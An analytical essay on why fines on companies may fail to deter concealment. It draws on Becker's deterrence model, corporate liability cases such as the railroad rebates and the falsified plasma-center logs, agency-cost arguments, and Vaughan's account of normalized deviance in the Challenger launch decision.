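# Organizational Pressure, Normalized Deviance and the Limits of Deterring Corporate Concealment

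## Deterrence by penalty and the question of who decides to conceal

Corporate concealment is the withholding or falsifying of information that a regulator, board, customer or superior is entitled to or relies on. Examples include blood-plasma center staff logging sterilizations they never carried out, and railroad managers publishing one freight rate while secretly refunding part of it to a favored customer. Governments have several ways of dealing with such conduct but rely heavily on punishing the company, the people responsible or both, as the sociologist Diane Vaughan observed in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998).

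Punishment can prevent concealment only if someone considers it beforehand. Rational-choice deterrence theory holds that people and firms do consider it, and refrain from wrongdoing when the expected penalty (its size multiplied by the chance of incurring it) exceeds the gain. In 1984 Robert Kagan and John Scholz called a manager who behaves this way an "amoral calculator", who breaks rules whenever the expected gain is larger. Vaughan granted that many violations may fit this description, but argued that scholars had assumed it far more often than they had tested it, partly because outsiders rarely see people decide to break a rule. If concealment grows out of schedules, targets and working habits below the boardroom, a bigger fine on the company may fall mostly on people who never decided to conceal anything.

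### Becker's rule

The economist Gary Becker gave the theory its standard form in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). To work out how much a society should spend on catching and punishing offenders, he needed a rule for when people offend. His rule is that a person commits an offense if its expected utility exceeds the utility of using his time and resources in some other way. (Utility is the value a person puts on an outcome, which need not rise in proportion to money.) Becker meant the rule to cover every kind of violation, including white-collar crime and tax evasion, and he denied that it required offenders to have perfect knowledge or calculate rapidly.

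Write Y for the income from the offense, p for the chance of conviction, F for the punishment expressed in money and U for utility. The expected utility of offending is then

EU = p × U(Y − F) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

For a risk-neutral person, utility rises linearly with money, so the right-hand side simplifies to Y − pF. If B is the amount by which Y exceeds what the honest course would have brought in, the person conceals when B is greater than p × F.

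Suppose the law requires a firm to report a product defect, but silence would be worth $100 million more to the firm than disclosure. The chance of detection is 20%, and the fine if detected is $600 million. The expected penalty is therefore $120 million, so the firm should disclose. Silence would leave it $100 million better off four times in five and $500 million worse off the fifth time, for an average loss of $20 million. But if the chance of detection fell to 15%, the expected penalty would drop to $90 million, and concealment would pay until the legislature raised the fine above about $667 million.

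For a firm indifferent to risk, only the product of p and F matters, so halving one while doubling the other leaves deterrence unchanged. Becker pointed out that detectives and courts cost money, whereas a fine only transfers it. The cheapest way to deter such offenders is therefore to catch very few of them and impose enormous fines. Offenders who dislike risk respond more to the size of the penalty, and those who enjoy it respond more to the chance of being caught. Becker thought the statistics of his day suggested that offenders enjoy risk, but those statistics covered seven felonies such as robbery and car theft, and they are a poor guide to how a company's legal department treats risk.

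Under this rule, an offender can lower p by destroying documents or withholding information from colleagues, so anyone who acts on the calculation has a reason to conceal the offence. B also includes any punishment that silence avoids, so a regulator who raises the penalty for the underlying fault without getting better at detecting it makes hiding the fault more attractive.

### How a company comes to be liable

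The worked example treats "the firm" as a single decision-maker that keeps the gain, makes the calculation and pays the fine. Prosecutors can charge a corporation, but its managers decide and act on its behalf. The criminologists Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues (2013) note in *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies* that corporations do not themselves act. "The firm decided to conceal the defect" is shorthand. It might mean that an engineer left a test result out of a report because her manager told her to, and that a director read the summary and asked nothing further. The shorthand is harmless as long as the people who made the choice also feel the gain and the penalty. When they do not, it hides what a theory of deterrence has to explain, which is why those people chose to conceal.

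American law can hold a company criminally liable for its employees' acts under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". According to the US Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, prosecutors must show that the employee or other agent acted within the scope of his duties and intended, at least in part, to benefit the company, even if he was also serving himself. The company need not have profited, and it can be convicted even if it had a policy against the conduct.

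In *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909), the U.S. Supreme Court established that Congress could punish companies for their employees' crimes. The railroad's published rate for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds for most of the period. Its general and assistant traffic managers agreed by letter to give one Detroit dealer an effective rate of 18 cents so that he would not ship his sugar by water. The shippers paid the full rate, then claimed the difference back. The trial court fined the company $108,000 and the assistant traffic manager $6,000. On appeal, the company argued that neither its board nor its stockholders had authorized a crime, and that fining the company punished innocent stockholders for what guilty employees had done. The Court rejected these arguments, saying that laws against rebates had failed while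 only individuals faced punishment, because the benefit went to the companies they acted for.

More than a century later, the Department of Justice takes nearly the opposite view. In its guidance, it tells prosecutors that because a corporation can act only through individuals, holding those individuals criminally liable may be the strongest deterrent to corporate wrongdoing. Both positions are defensible, and which one suits a given case depends on whether the person who did the concealing was carrying out the company's wishes or his own.

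Convicting a company does not establish who decided to conceal misconduct, because the federal test does not depend on what senior management knew. A narrower rule, described in the Office of Justice Programs' *Corporate Criminal Liability*, makes the company liable only if the board or a "high managerial agent" ordered, committed or recklessly tolerated the offense. Critics have called the federal rule too broad for more than a hundred years. In *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad*, the legal scholar W. Robert Thomas (2021) agrees but adds that it is also too narrow, since it misses misconduct it ought to catch. One gap follows from the rule's own terms, because it attributes an employee's crime to the company and so cannot apply where no employee has committed one.

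### Three accounts of who conceals

Three rival accounts of concealment follow from these possibilities. They differ over who makes the choice, and over whether anyone makes it at all.

On the *top-down account*, senior managers know the awkward fact, see how disclosure would hurt the firm, and choose silence on its behalf. The worked example describes this kind of decision, and some real cases look like it. Vaughan cites Gilbert Geis's 1967 study of price-fixing among makers of heavy electrical equipment, in which chief executives said they had known the collusion was illegal while they were taking part in it. She also cites the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture in a collision. Company documents compared the cost of a redesign with a money value for the lives that would be lost without one. Nobody knows how common such weighing is. In 1989 Peter Grabosky examined 17 case studies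 of misconduct by public bodies and found evidence of a careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. But public bodies are not companies, and a case study written afterwards can easily miss a calculation that nobody put on paper.

The *middle-manager account* places the decision to conceal a level or two lower in the firm. A middle manager answers to senior management for a target and directs the people who must meet it. If the target is out of reach, he may falsify the result to protect his job or prospects, and he then has to deceive his superiors as well as the regulator. His calculation of whether to conceal can lead to a quite different decision from the firm's.

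Something similar happened at a company that collected and sold blood plasma, according to the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Automated Medical Laboratories Inc* (1985). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had twice closed the company's center in Richmond, Virginia, for taking too much blood from donors and keeping incomplete records. The company set up a compliance office under a regional manager, Hugo Partucci. Before an inspection that would decide whether Richmond could reopen, members of that office falsified the logs or told staff to do so, apparently on Partucci's instructions. Staff entered equipment tests that nobody had run and false figures for the number of overbled donors. At trial the company maintained that Partucci had hidden this from its officers and acted for his own benefit. The judges doubted that he would have testified to that, and held that it would not have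 cleared the company anyway, because he and his team had acted within their authority. His ambition was no defense either, because his advancement depended on the company staying out of trouble with the FDA, so he was also acting for its benefit. The company was fined $1,000. The threat that mattered at Richmond was that the center would stay closed, which the false logs were meant to prevent.

On the *normalization account*, people leave a familiar anomaly out of a report, or sign for a check that everyone skips, because that is how the work gets done, and nobody chooses concealment as such. Vaughan developed the concept of the normalization of deviance from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. It describes the process by which a group comes to accept what outsiders would call a departure from the standard. Division of labor can produce a similar result even when standards don't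 slip. Vaughan points to violations made up of many steps, each legitimate on its own, in which some of the people involved had no idea that the steps added up to an offense.

The accounts imply different things about what an investigator should find and what would happen if a legislature raised the fine on the firm.

| Account | Who knew | Hiding of tracks | Effect of a larger fine on the firm |
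|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down | Senior managers and those they instructed | From regulators, customers and the public | Concealment stops once the expected penalty exceeds the gain |
| Middle-manager | The manager and some subordinates, but not their superiors | From superiors as well as outsiders | Little, unless superiors pass the penalty down or check more closely |
| Normalization | Many people knew the facts; few or none saw anything to hide | None; the practice shows up in ordinary paperwork | None directly, since nobody sees an offense to which the fine applies |

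Concealment is the most telling of these signs. In the railroad case, the trial judge told jurors that they could infer a guilty purpose from secrecy, and there was plenty of it: a letter marked private and confidential, payment by bank draft instead of an ordinary company check, destroyed claims and a missing account book. Open paperwork is good evidence that the people who wrote it saw nothing wrong, but the absence of incriminating paper is weaker evidence of innocence because it may only mean that someone was careful.

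Whether someone knew is also not always a yes-or-no question. A senior manager can set a target that he suspects no honest method will meet, then deliberately avoid asking how his staff met it. This case falls somewhere between the top-down and middle-manager accounts, and "recklessly tolerated" is presumably meant to cover it.

The effect of fines is even harder to interpret. If a legislature doubles a fine and concealment continues as before, the firm could still be an amoral calculator. With a 1% chance of detection, a $600 million fine amounts to an expected penalty of $6 million, and doubling it to $1.2 billion raises that to only $12 million, far below a gain of $100 million. A purely calculating board would continue to conceal. A fall in concealment would be ambiguous too. The larger fine might frighten the board into paying for better audits, and the auditors might then catch a middle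 manager's falsified figures or question a habit that everyone on the shop floor had stopped noticing. In that case the fine would have worked even though the people doing the concealing never considered it.

A single case can also support more than one account. Vaughan lists the Pinto among the cases that lent support to the amoral calculator account. The Society Pages' *Bad Apples or Bad Culture* (2015) treats it as an example of normalization, in which people at Ford classed ruptured tanks as an acceptable risk because the company's safety priorities and long-standing industry norms had taught them to. The two accounts are compatible if they describe different people, or the same people at different times.

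The explanation for a concealment can change as a case goes on, as it could have at the plasma company. The falsification continued after Partucci left in December 1979, perhaps as routine, but it had not come to look normal to the several employees who reported it to the FDA in March 1980. At about the same time, a vice-president learned of it and told staff that the company's lawyer would notify the agency. Had the vice-president chosen to keep quiet, senior management would have been concealing the falsification as well as a middle manager.

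A company can come to conceal a problem in stages. Engineers get used to a bad reading and stop reporting it. A manager later realizes what the reading means and keeps it from his superiors until a deadline has passed. A director finds out the following year and decides to say nothing. A larger fine on the company bears directly on the director's choice, but by then customers have been relying on the false information for years.

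## Economic theory on why a fine on the firm may not move the manager

On the middle-manager account, the person applying Becker's rule weighs his own bonus and job, which the company's fine hardly affects. Economists call this divergence between a manager's interests and his employer's an agency problem, and they call the resulting losses agency costs. Alexander and Cohen (1999) applied the idea to corporate crime in *Why do corporations become criminals?*, which examines how crime relates to who owns the firm. If crime is an agency cost, shareholders lose by it, and managers who own a large part of the company should tolerate less of it because they pay more of the fine. A larger stake would instead give managers more reason to offend if shareholders profit from crime.

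Much therefore depends on pass-through, meaning the share of a penalty on the firm that is felt by the person whose decision caused it.

### Who pays the fine

Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, work through an example in which shareholders give the manager running their company 0.4% of its profits, just enough to make him do what they want. He therefore loses 0.4 cents of every dollar the company pays in fines. Someone who runs a single plant and holds $200,000 of shares in a company worth $20 billion owns only 0.001% of it. A $600 million fine would cost him about $6,000, and if the chance of detection is 20%, his expected loss is about $1,200.

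In *No Soul to Damn* (1981), the legal scholar John Coffee described how the cost of a corporate fine also falls on people other than the managers responsible. Stockholders lose first, then bondholders and other creditors, whose loans become riskier. If the fine threatens the company's solvency, the company lays off workers who gained nothing from the offense. Where competition is weak, it may also recover the money from customers, who may be the people the law was meant to protect. Shareholders could in principle sue the managers responsible, but Coffee found that the courts of his day had made such suits very hard to win.

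Khanna (2004), in *Corporate Crime Legislation*, argues that when scandals force Congress to act, corporate interests may prefer new corporate criminal laws to the alternatives, partly because a charge against the company can deflect blame from its executives.

### The manager's sums

In the earlier example, hiding a product defect would cost the firm $20 million on average, so its board should disclose it. Now suppose the defect first shows up in a test that one manager is responsible for, and only he and his staff know the result. The figures below are invented, like the earlier ones.

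If the manager hides the failure, he earns a bonus of $150,000. He also avoids a 30% risk of losing a job worth $400,000 to him, which adds $120,000 and brings his gain to $270,000. There is a 20% chance that the regulator discovers the concealment and, if it does, a 50% chance that investigators trace it to him. Being caught would cost him $800,000 in lost earnings, legal bills and penalties, so his expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × $800,000, or $80,000. His expected net gain from hiding the failure is therefore $190,000. Doubling the company's fine would give the board far more reason to disclose, but it would not change the manager's gain or his expected loss.

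| Change | Manager's gain from hiding | His expected penalty | Does he hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $270,000 | $80,000 | Yes |
| Firm's fine doubled | $270,000 | $80,000 | Yes |
| Investigators trace every discovery to him | $270,000 | $160,000 | Yes |
| Missing the target costs him the bonus but not the job | $150,000 | $80,000 | Yes |
| Missing the target costs him neither | $0 | $80,000 | No |
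| His loss if caught rises to $3 million | $270,000 | $300,000 | No |

At the current 10% chance of a discovery that leads back to him, the manager's personal loss would have to exceed $2.7 million before he disclosed. If the loss stayed at $800,000, that chance would have to rise to about 34%. Perfect tracing alone would not achieve this, because the regulator finds only one concealment in five. The employer could more easily get him to disclose by no longer punishing the missed target, but it would have to remove most of the penalty. A manager whose job is safe still hides the failure to keep his bonus.

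Coffee made the same argument with different numbers. He reasoned that a 40% risk of being caught would deter most companies from a crime, but may not deter a manager who faces a 50% chance of dismissal if he obeys the law and misses his profit quota. Even the threat of a personal conviction may be too weak, because an employer's punishments, though milder than the state's, are much more likely. In another of Coffee's examples, a division manager can secure a foreign arms sale only by paying a bribe. The manager regards a conviction as three times as bad as losing his post, but he puts the chance of conviction at 25% and the chance of losing his post without the sale at 75%, so the two threats balance.

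Coffee concluded that most corporate crime starts at lower and middle levels, where headquarters demands, say, 15% more profit and lets the division decide how to achieve it. His fairly thin evidence included press reports, a *Fortune* survey in which chief executives were seldom implicated except over illegal political contributions, and cases such as that of the Ford engineers who tampered with cars undergoing federal emissions tests. Ford paid $7 million in penalties, but Coffee doubted that senior managers had approved the tampering, since nobody could have rigged the tests for long. However, a chief executive who avoids learning of wrongdoing will seldom be implicated either. Coffee also said he had deliberately exaggerated his portrait of the pressured manager.

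### Why the real penalty may be smaller still

The $80,000 figure is probably too high. A defect may take years to surface, and by then the manager may have moved to another company and his successors may have signed later versions of the same report. Admati and colleagues also note that responsibility in a large company is spread so widely that it is hard to identify individuals to hold accountable. Prosecutors often have to prove intent as well. Intent is easier to prove in a price-fixing case, where evidence that competitors discussed prices is nearly enough, than in a safety case, where, as Coffee observed, the people involved can tell themselves they were exercising judgment.

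Delay makes a penalty weaker even when investigators find the right person. The manager gets the bonus this year. If the $800,000 loss comes five years from now and he discounts the future at 10% a year, its present value to him is just under $500,000, and his expected penalty drops to about $50,000.

A court also cannot collect $2.7 million from someone who does not have it. Prison avoids this limit, so Coffee thought individuals were easier to deter than companies in this one respect. But a longer sentence does not make conviction more likely, and Admati and colleagues point out that governments have often been reluctant to prosecute executives and often lost when they tried.

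Companies can also pay on a manager's behalf. Many promise to cover their executives' civil penalties or buy insurance against them. Delaware law excludes deliberate fraud from such cover, but the exclusion applies only after a final court judgment, and few cases reach one. This protection matters most when the company benefited from the misconduct. A board whose company lost $20 million because a plant manager lied has little reason to protect him, unless he has damaging information about his superiors.

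### When the manager sees nothing to punish

The calculations so far assume that the manager knows he is concealing something. Let q be the chance of punishment as he sees it and L the loss he would suffer if punished. He discloses if q × L exceeds his gain of $270,000. If it never occurs to him that leaving out the test result is an offense, q is zero. Then q × L is zero however large L is, and neither a $2.7 million penalty nor a life sentence would lead him to disclose. Coffee similarly wrote that a person who does not realize he is committing a crime will perceive very little risk of being caught.

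Zero is the extreme case, and *Battle for Our Souls* (2023), by the legal scholars Jennifer Arlen and Lewis Kornhauser, describes one that is probably more common. Drawing on research in psychology, they argue that people make most decisions quickly and intuitively. Someone may know a law and still break it to his own advantage without feeling guilty, unless the law is prominent in his mind when he chooses. Employers largely control whether the law is prominent, through training, time pressure, targets and their willingness to discipline offenders. On this view, a fine on the company might help where a threat to the manager would not, provided that it led the company to change what he has in mind when he fills in the report.

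### Fining the firm so that it polices its staff

Economists of the Chicago School, including Richard Posner, give a broader version of that answer. They say that if the fine is large enough, the firm will police its own employees. In the worked example, each concealment costs the firm $20 million on average, and doubling the fine raises that to $140 million. A board facing such losses could hire inspectors who find more than 34% of hidden failures and trace them to the right manager, or it could stop tying pay to the test result. Either step would change the manager's calculation. Coffee granted that a firm has advantages in policing its employees. It already watches them, need not meet a court's standards of due process, and can usually dismiss someone on suspicion.

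A fine gives the firm a reason to control its managers only if the firm expects concealment to lose money, and often the state cannot make the fine large enough. A company cannot pay more than it has, a limit Coffee named the deterrence trap. Suppose a company worth $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime that carries an 8% risk of being caught. The fine needed to cancel the expected gain is $12.5 million, which is more than the company could pay. Judges rarely impose fines near that limit anyway, because they can see who would suffer. In the electrical equipment price-fixing conspiracy of the 1950s, the average corporate fine was $16,550. A firm that expects to profit despite the fines will see a convicted manager as unlucky and leave its controls unchanged.

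Shareholders who profit from misconduct can even weaken the fine's effect. When Admati and colleagues introduced a modest corporate fine into their example, the manager cut the harmful activity from 0.36 to 0.26 of the company's resources. The fine also weakened his incentive to work, so shareholders earned more by raising his share of profits slightly, from 0.40% to 0.42%. The harmful activity then rose to 0.30, which undid about two-fifths of the fine's effect. Shareholders in the model need not intend this result, because they only choose the contract that earns them the most.

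Coffee's remedy was to make convicted companies pay in newly issued shares. A company's market value usually far exceeds its cash, so the penalty could be much larger without forcing layoffs. It would also lower the share price, and with it the value of executives' stock options, and create a block of shares that a hostile bidder could buy. Forty years later, Coffee (2021) was still arguing for this on the University of Oxford's law blog, writing that cash fines now seem mainly to produce rises in the share price. An equity fine would raise pass-through for the people at the top, but the plant manager with 0.001% of the stock would barely notice it.

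### Why a firm may prefer not to look

Even if the fine is large enough and the board sincerely wants concealment to stop, the board may decide not to search for it. Under the federal rule, a form of strict liability, a company's efforts at prevention are no defense, and whatever its auditors find can become evidence against it. Arlen set out this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). She later told Corporate Crime Reporter, in the interview *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, that the rule discouraged firms from detecting crimes, reporting them and cooperating, which the government most needed them to do.

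Another invented example shows how this can happen. Without audits, managers at a large firm conceal ten failures over a decade and the regulator finds 20% of them, so the firm expects to pay two fines. With audits, managers grow more cautious and conceal only five, but the audits leave records that help the regulator find 60%, so the firm expects to pay three. If each fine is $600 million, auditing raises the firm's expected fines from $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion, excluding the cost of the audits themselves, even though it halves the number of concealed failures. If the legislature doubles the fine, the increase in expected fines from auditing also doubles, from $600 million to $1.2 billion.

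Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, distinguish two ways a firm can control employee misconduct. Preventive measures, such as tighter financial controls or better pay for managers who obey the law, make misconduct harder or less rewarding without affecting the state's chance of discovering it. Policing measures, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, raise that chance. Strict liability encourages a firm to prevent misconduct, since every offense avoided may save a fine, but it can punish a firm for policing. A company under strict liability might therefore ease the target that tempted the manager to lie, yet avoid asking whether he had already done so.

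Employees may also reasonably doubt a company's threat to investigate and dismiss offenders, because after an offense has happened, doing so can look like pure cost to the company. The threat is easier to believe if the law penalizes a company for failing to investigate.

For most cases, Arlen and Kraakman prefer a "composite" regime, in which the law sets a high penalty and reduces it for firms that have met their duties to monitor, investigate and report. A firm that met all these duties still pays the harm done divided by the probability of detection. If it paid nothing, it could expand a harmful line of business without bearing the cost.

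Suppose each concealment in the audit example does $120 million of harm. The reduced fine for the firm that audits is $120 million divided by 0.6, or $200 million. It expects to pay three of these fines, or $600 million, while a firm that does not audit still expects to pay at least $1.2 billion. Auditing, which cost the firm $600 million under the flat fine, now saves it at least that much. The firm's expected fines also equal the harm its managers do, since five concealments at $120 million each come to $600 million.

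The calculation depends on setting the right discount, which would require a regulator to estimate both the harm and how far the audits had raised the chance of detection. The federal Sentencing Guidelines of 1991 already reduced fines for companies with compliance programs, and many states protected companies' environmental audits from use as evidence, but Arlen and Kraakman thought neither gave firms adequate reason to monitor, investigate and report.

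### Where self-policing fails

Admati and colleagues make the most serious case against such discounts. In one version of their model, a company accepts a 40% discount on its fine in return for a compliance program that raises the chance of detection in each period from 40% to 60%. The misconduct lasts a third less time on average, but the company does nearly three times as much of it because it is more profitable, and expected harm rises from 7.1 to 8.7 in the model's units. If the government required the same program and gave no discount, harm would drop to 5.1. When the opportunity for misconduct arises only once, a voluntary discount can never reduce the harm, because the company accepts it only if it lowers the expected fine.

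But the result does not hold for every fine. With the original fine set half as high, the same discount reduces harm from 13.1 to 10.9. The model also has a single manager, whose pay the shareholders can adjust until he does what they want. That differs from the Richmond plasma center, where, according to the company, a manager had deceived his superiors. Arlen and Kraakman's scheme suits a firm that loses from its employees' concealment and needs a reason to search for it. For a firm that gains from concealment, the discount makes concealment less expensive. A prosecutor who has a falsified test report may not know which kind of firm she is dealing with, and the firm has reason to say that it was deceived.

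A firm can also earn the reduced fine with a compliance program that looks impressive but does not make detection more likely. Coffee wrote in 2021 that there was little evidence that corporate compliance plans work. If regulators cannot tell an effective program from an ineffective one, the reduction just lowers the penalty for concealment.

The firm's response to a fine also depends on its executives, who set the audit budget and have agency problems of their own. A chief executive with the 0.4% share in Admati and colleagues' example bears $80,000 of the firm's average loss of $20 million per concealment, which is less than the plant manager's bonus. He may also retire before anyone discovers the concealment. Coffee suspected that some senior executives would rather not hear how their divisions meet their targets. Even a fine large enough to worry shareholders may give these executives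 little reason to ask how the targets were met.

Even a board that wants to know about failures depends on someone below it to recognize them. If the engineers, their manager and the auditors all regard the bad test as an ordinary result, they will see no misconduct to report, even if they have a duty to report it.

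## How NASA came to accept damaged boosters, reconstructed from its records

When engineers took apart the space shuttle's booster rockets after a flight, they sometimes found that hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber-like seals in the joints. They reported the damage to their superiors and recommended flying again, and their superiors agreed. On January 28, 1986, the seals in a joint failed at ignition. The shuttle Challenger disintegrated 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts.

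A Presidential Commission investigated, and the press soon turned its explanation into accepted history. By this account, Congress had underfunded the shuttle, so NASA needed income from commercial satellites and had to fly often. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, the booster contractor, warned against launching in the cold weather forecast. NASA managers went ahead to keep to the schedule, and broke the agency's own rules by not passing the warning to their superiors. In this version, the culprits were middle managers who acted as amoral calculators.

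Vaughan concluded that the accepted story was wrong, though she agreed that production pressure (from schedules, costs and targets) played a critical part. In her account, managers and engineers together came to believe that damaged seals were safe to fly, and they followed NASA's rules throughout.

### What the archive showed

In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalled that she chose Challenger as an example of misconduct by an organization that does not seek profit. In the thirteenth month of the project, she checked three of the most controversial rule violations in the Commission's report against NASA's written procedures and found that all three actions complied. She discarded her hypothesis and began reconstructing every decision about the boosters from 1977 onward. She worked on this until 1996, when she published *The Challenger Launch Decision*.

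Vaughan could read what participants had written at the time, whereas most research on corporate wrongdoing relies on what people say afterwards. She could do this because the Commission had demanded every NASA document on the boosters and deposited them in the National Archives. She described the collection in 1998 as more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents, and in 2004 as more than 122,000 pages. It included engineering charts, memos, risk assessments and about 9,000 pages of testimony from 160 interviews by government investigators. For each decision, she compared what the participants later said with what the documents showed they had done. She also conducted her own interviews, but waited until 1992 to question the five NASA managers at the center of the accepted story, so that she would know enough to ask them something new.

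One of the supposed violations concerned a "launch constraint", a status that NASA gave to serious safety problems. Managers imposed one on the boosters in 1985 after a flight with extensive O-ring damage. The booster project manager waived it before each remaining flight that year, although nobody had fixed the problem. Commission members took "waive" to mean "ignore". Under NASA's procedures, however, a launch constraint required an extra review rather than a halt to flights. A waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after engineers completed that review.

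The Commission also misread some of the warnings. It reported that in 1977 Leon Ray, a NASA technician, had called the joint design unacceptable. His memo actually said that making no change to the design was unacceptable, and listed changes that would fix it. The distinction is slight, since either way the design had to change. More importantly, Ray later joined the team that made the changes and then accepted the risk. In 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned of "catastrophe". The word sounds unmistakable to an outsider, but at NASA it was an official category for the effects of a part's failure, and more than 700 parts were in it. People who wanted to convey real alarm talked about having "a bad day".

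Vaughan blamed these errors on the Commission's working conditions. It had three months to finish, so its members relied on briefings from investigators and searched the documents by keyword, which separated memos from the decisions around them. Fifteen working engineers took part in the discussion on the eve of the launch. The Commission heard public testimony from the seven who opposed launching, but from none who favored it.

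The signed waivers and charts are strong evidence that the booster team was not hiding the damage, but weaker evidence about its motives, because a manager who cared only about the schedule could also have filled in every form correctly.

### How damage became an acceptable risk

The shuttle was experimental, and NASA acknowledged before its first flight that engineers could not eliminate all the danger. NASA's procedures therefore required the team responsible for each part to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The booster team's decisions followed the same cycle repeatedly.

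1. Engineers inspected the boosters after a flight and found damage they had not expected.
2. The team treated the damage as a sign of danger and raised its estimate of the risk.
3. Engineers looked for the cause, ran tests and calculated how much damage the joint could tolerate.
4. If the damage fell within that limit, or they had corrected what seemed to be a local fault, the team reclassified the joint as an acceptable risk and defended this judgment before its superiors.
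5. The shuttle flew and returned safely, and the decision became a precedent for accepting similar damage next time.

The limit on acceptable damage could rise in small steps, as an invented example shows. Suppose tests show that a seal can lose 30% of its thickness and still hold, and the team accepts a loss of 5%. After a safe flight, a loss of 8% looks only slightly worse than one that proved harmless, and later 12% looks only slightly worse than 8%. The team can reach 12% without ever deciding whether a seal designed not to erode at all should fly after losing that much.

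Several things made each incident less alarming. The engineers expected problems with a new design, and because NASA reused the shuttle, they expected every flight to leave some damage to repair. Most flights left the O-rings intact. When damage occurred, the engineers would find a cause specific to that flight and fix it, and several trouble-free flights might follow. By the time erosion became frequent, they were used to it. Vaughan called the process "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

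The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared the flights to Russian roulette, saying that NASA kept flying because it had got away with it the last time. Vaughan replied that the engineers relied on analysis as well as luck, and that the words "acceptable risk" appeared on the charts for other shuttle parts too. Her reply shows that they were following procedure, but it does not fully answer Feynman's objection, because a team can follow procedure and still draw too much comfort from a handful of successes. By her own account, the team knew that the joints worked but not why, and it counted each safe return in favor of the next flight.

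### Why nobody stopped it

Vaughan gave three causes for the normalization of deviance at NASA. One was the team's culture, which she called the "production of culture". Its members developed a shared belief that the joints were safe enough by solving problems together, and once that belief was official, they judged new evidence by it.

The "culture of production" was the wider expectations that made continuing to fly seem reasonable. NASA had inherited a demand for rigorous, quantitative engineering from the Apollo moon program. In the 1970s its leaders won approval for the shuttle by promising Congress a reusable "space bus" that would largely pay for itself, which made cost and schedule concerns too. Heavier use of contractors then brought many new rules and more paperwork. The team tried to satisfy all three demands. It supported its judgment with numbers, was reluctant to halt flights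 for the long tests that might have settled its doubts, and felt reassured that its conclusions were sound because it had followed every procedure.

Production pressure also influenced which problems received attention. A booster project manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on parachutes, because if they failed, the boosters sank and NASA lost expensive hardware. "On the joints, we were just eroding O-rings," he said. In his account, a financial problem received more attention than a safety problem, though nobody chose to endanger a crew.

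Both managers and engineers thought this way. Engineers were trained for workplaces where people constantly trade safety against cost, and the booster engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had helped write the earlier assessments that found the joints acceptable. NASA did not always hold to its schedule, either. It had already postponed Challenger three times and the previous shuttle flight seven times, and the same booster engineers had once obtained a two-month delay.

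The remaining cause was structural secrecy, the way division of labor, hierarchy and specialist language hide information without anyone intending it. To guard against this, NASA made the booster team defend its conclusions before each launch in a four-level Flight Readiness Review, where people from outside the team looked for flaws. But the shuttle had about 60,000 parts, and the reviewers depended on each team's own engineering. At the lowest level, engineers might argue all day over thick packets of charts. By the top level, Vaughan found, the discussion of the boosters had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and the contradictory data had dropped out. Outside safety panels visited only occasionally and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers thought it serious.

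Senior officials knew that the O-rings were eroding, but they did not realize how uncertain the engineers' explanation was. A summary can misinform its reader in this way even if every sentence in it is true.

### The night before the launch

On January 27, two weeks after NASA had cleared Challenger to fly, a forecast of unusual cold led to an emergency teleconference among 34 people at NASA and contractor sites in Utah, Alabama and Florida. For the first time, Thiokol's engineers recommended against a launch.

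The engineers had prepared in a hurry because they wanted a decision before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would begin in Florida. They divided up the charts and faxed them without checking them together. NASA managers spotted errors that contradicted the engineers' own argument. The managers usually challenged engineers at such meetings, but this time, surprised by such a weak case for a costly delay, they were unusually harsh.

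Thiokol's representatives then left the line to confer privately. The company's senior managers overruled their engineers and returned to the line to recommend launching. There was no video link, and nobody in Alabama or Florida knew that the engineers in Utah still objected. The engineers did not know that people at the other sites had expected the launch to be called off. Others who had relevant information kept quiet because they had not worked on the boosters recently or thought it was not their place to speak. According to Vaughan, all but one of the contractor's engineers expected more damage to the seals but not a catastrophe. The one who feared a catastrophe said nothing on the line, because NASA's norms limited who could speak during an engineering decision.

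The engineers had data linking cold to booster damage, although several later said they had lacked the data to convince NASA. After the accident, two members of the Commission's staff, neither of them an engineer, plotted temperature against damage for every previous launch, and the chart showed a clear link. Vaughan believed the chart would have stopped the launch. That is plausible, since NASA's managers were demanding this kind of evidence, but nobody can know how they would have responded to an unfamiliar chart near midnight. She also thought the demand was misplaced. Insisting on numbers makes sense when engineers want to show that a launch is safe, but when the people closest to the hardware are worried about conditions they have never met before, their judgment may be reason enough to wait.

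### What a penalty could have changed

In her 1998 article, Vaughan used the case to argue that punishment often cannot deter this kind of conduct. People who regard their conduct as normal and correct expect only benefits from it, so their perceived chance of punishment, q, is zero. For a related reason, she doubted surveys that ask managers about hypothetical offenses, since the questions tell respondents that the conduct is a violation.

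NASA's staff already had a stronger reason to avoid an accident than any fine could have given them. If they had thought a disaster was likely, they would surely have delayed the launch rather than risk killing seven people. But they underestimated the risk, and a larger penalty for causing a disaster does not correct a mistaken belief that one is unlikely.

But the case cannot show directly how people respond to legal penalties, because by Vaughan's account nobody broke a rule that carried one. A penalty might also work by making people check their beliefs. If officials had faced punishment for approving a flight without comparing damage across all previous launches, someone might have drawn the missing chart. Her argument is weaker still for the last night, when several engineers expected harm and said so. Thiokol's managers almost certainly knew of the objection they had just overruled,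 and a duty to report it to everyone on the call would at least have applied to a choice they knew they were making.

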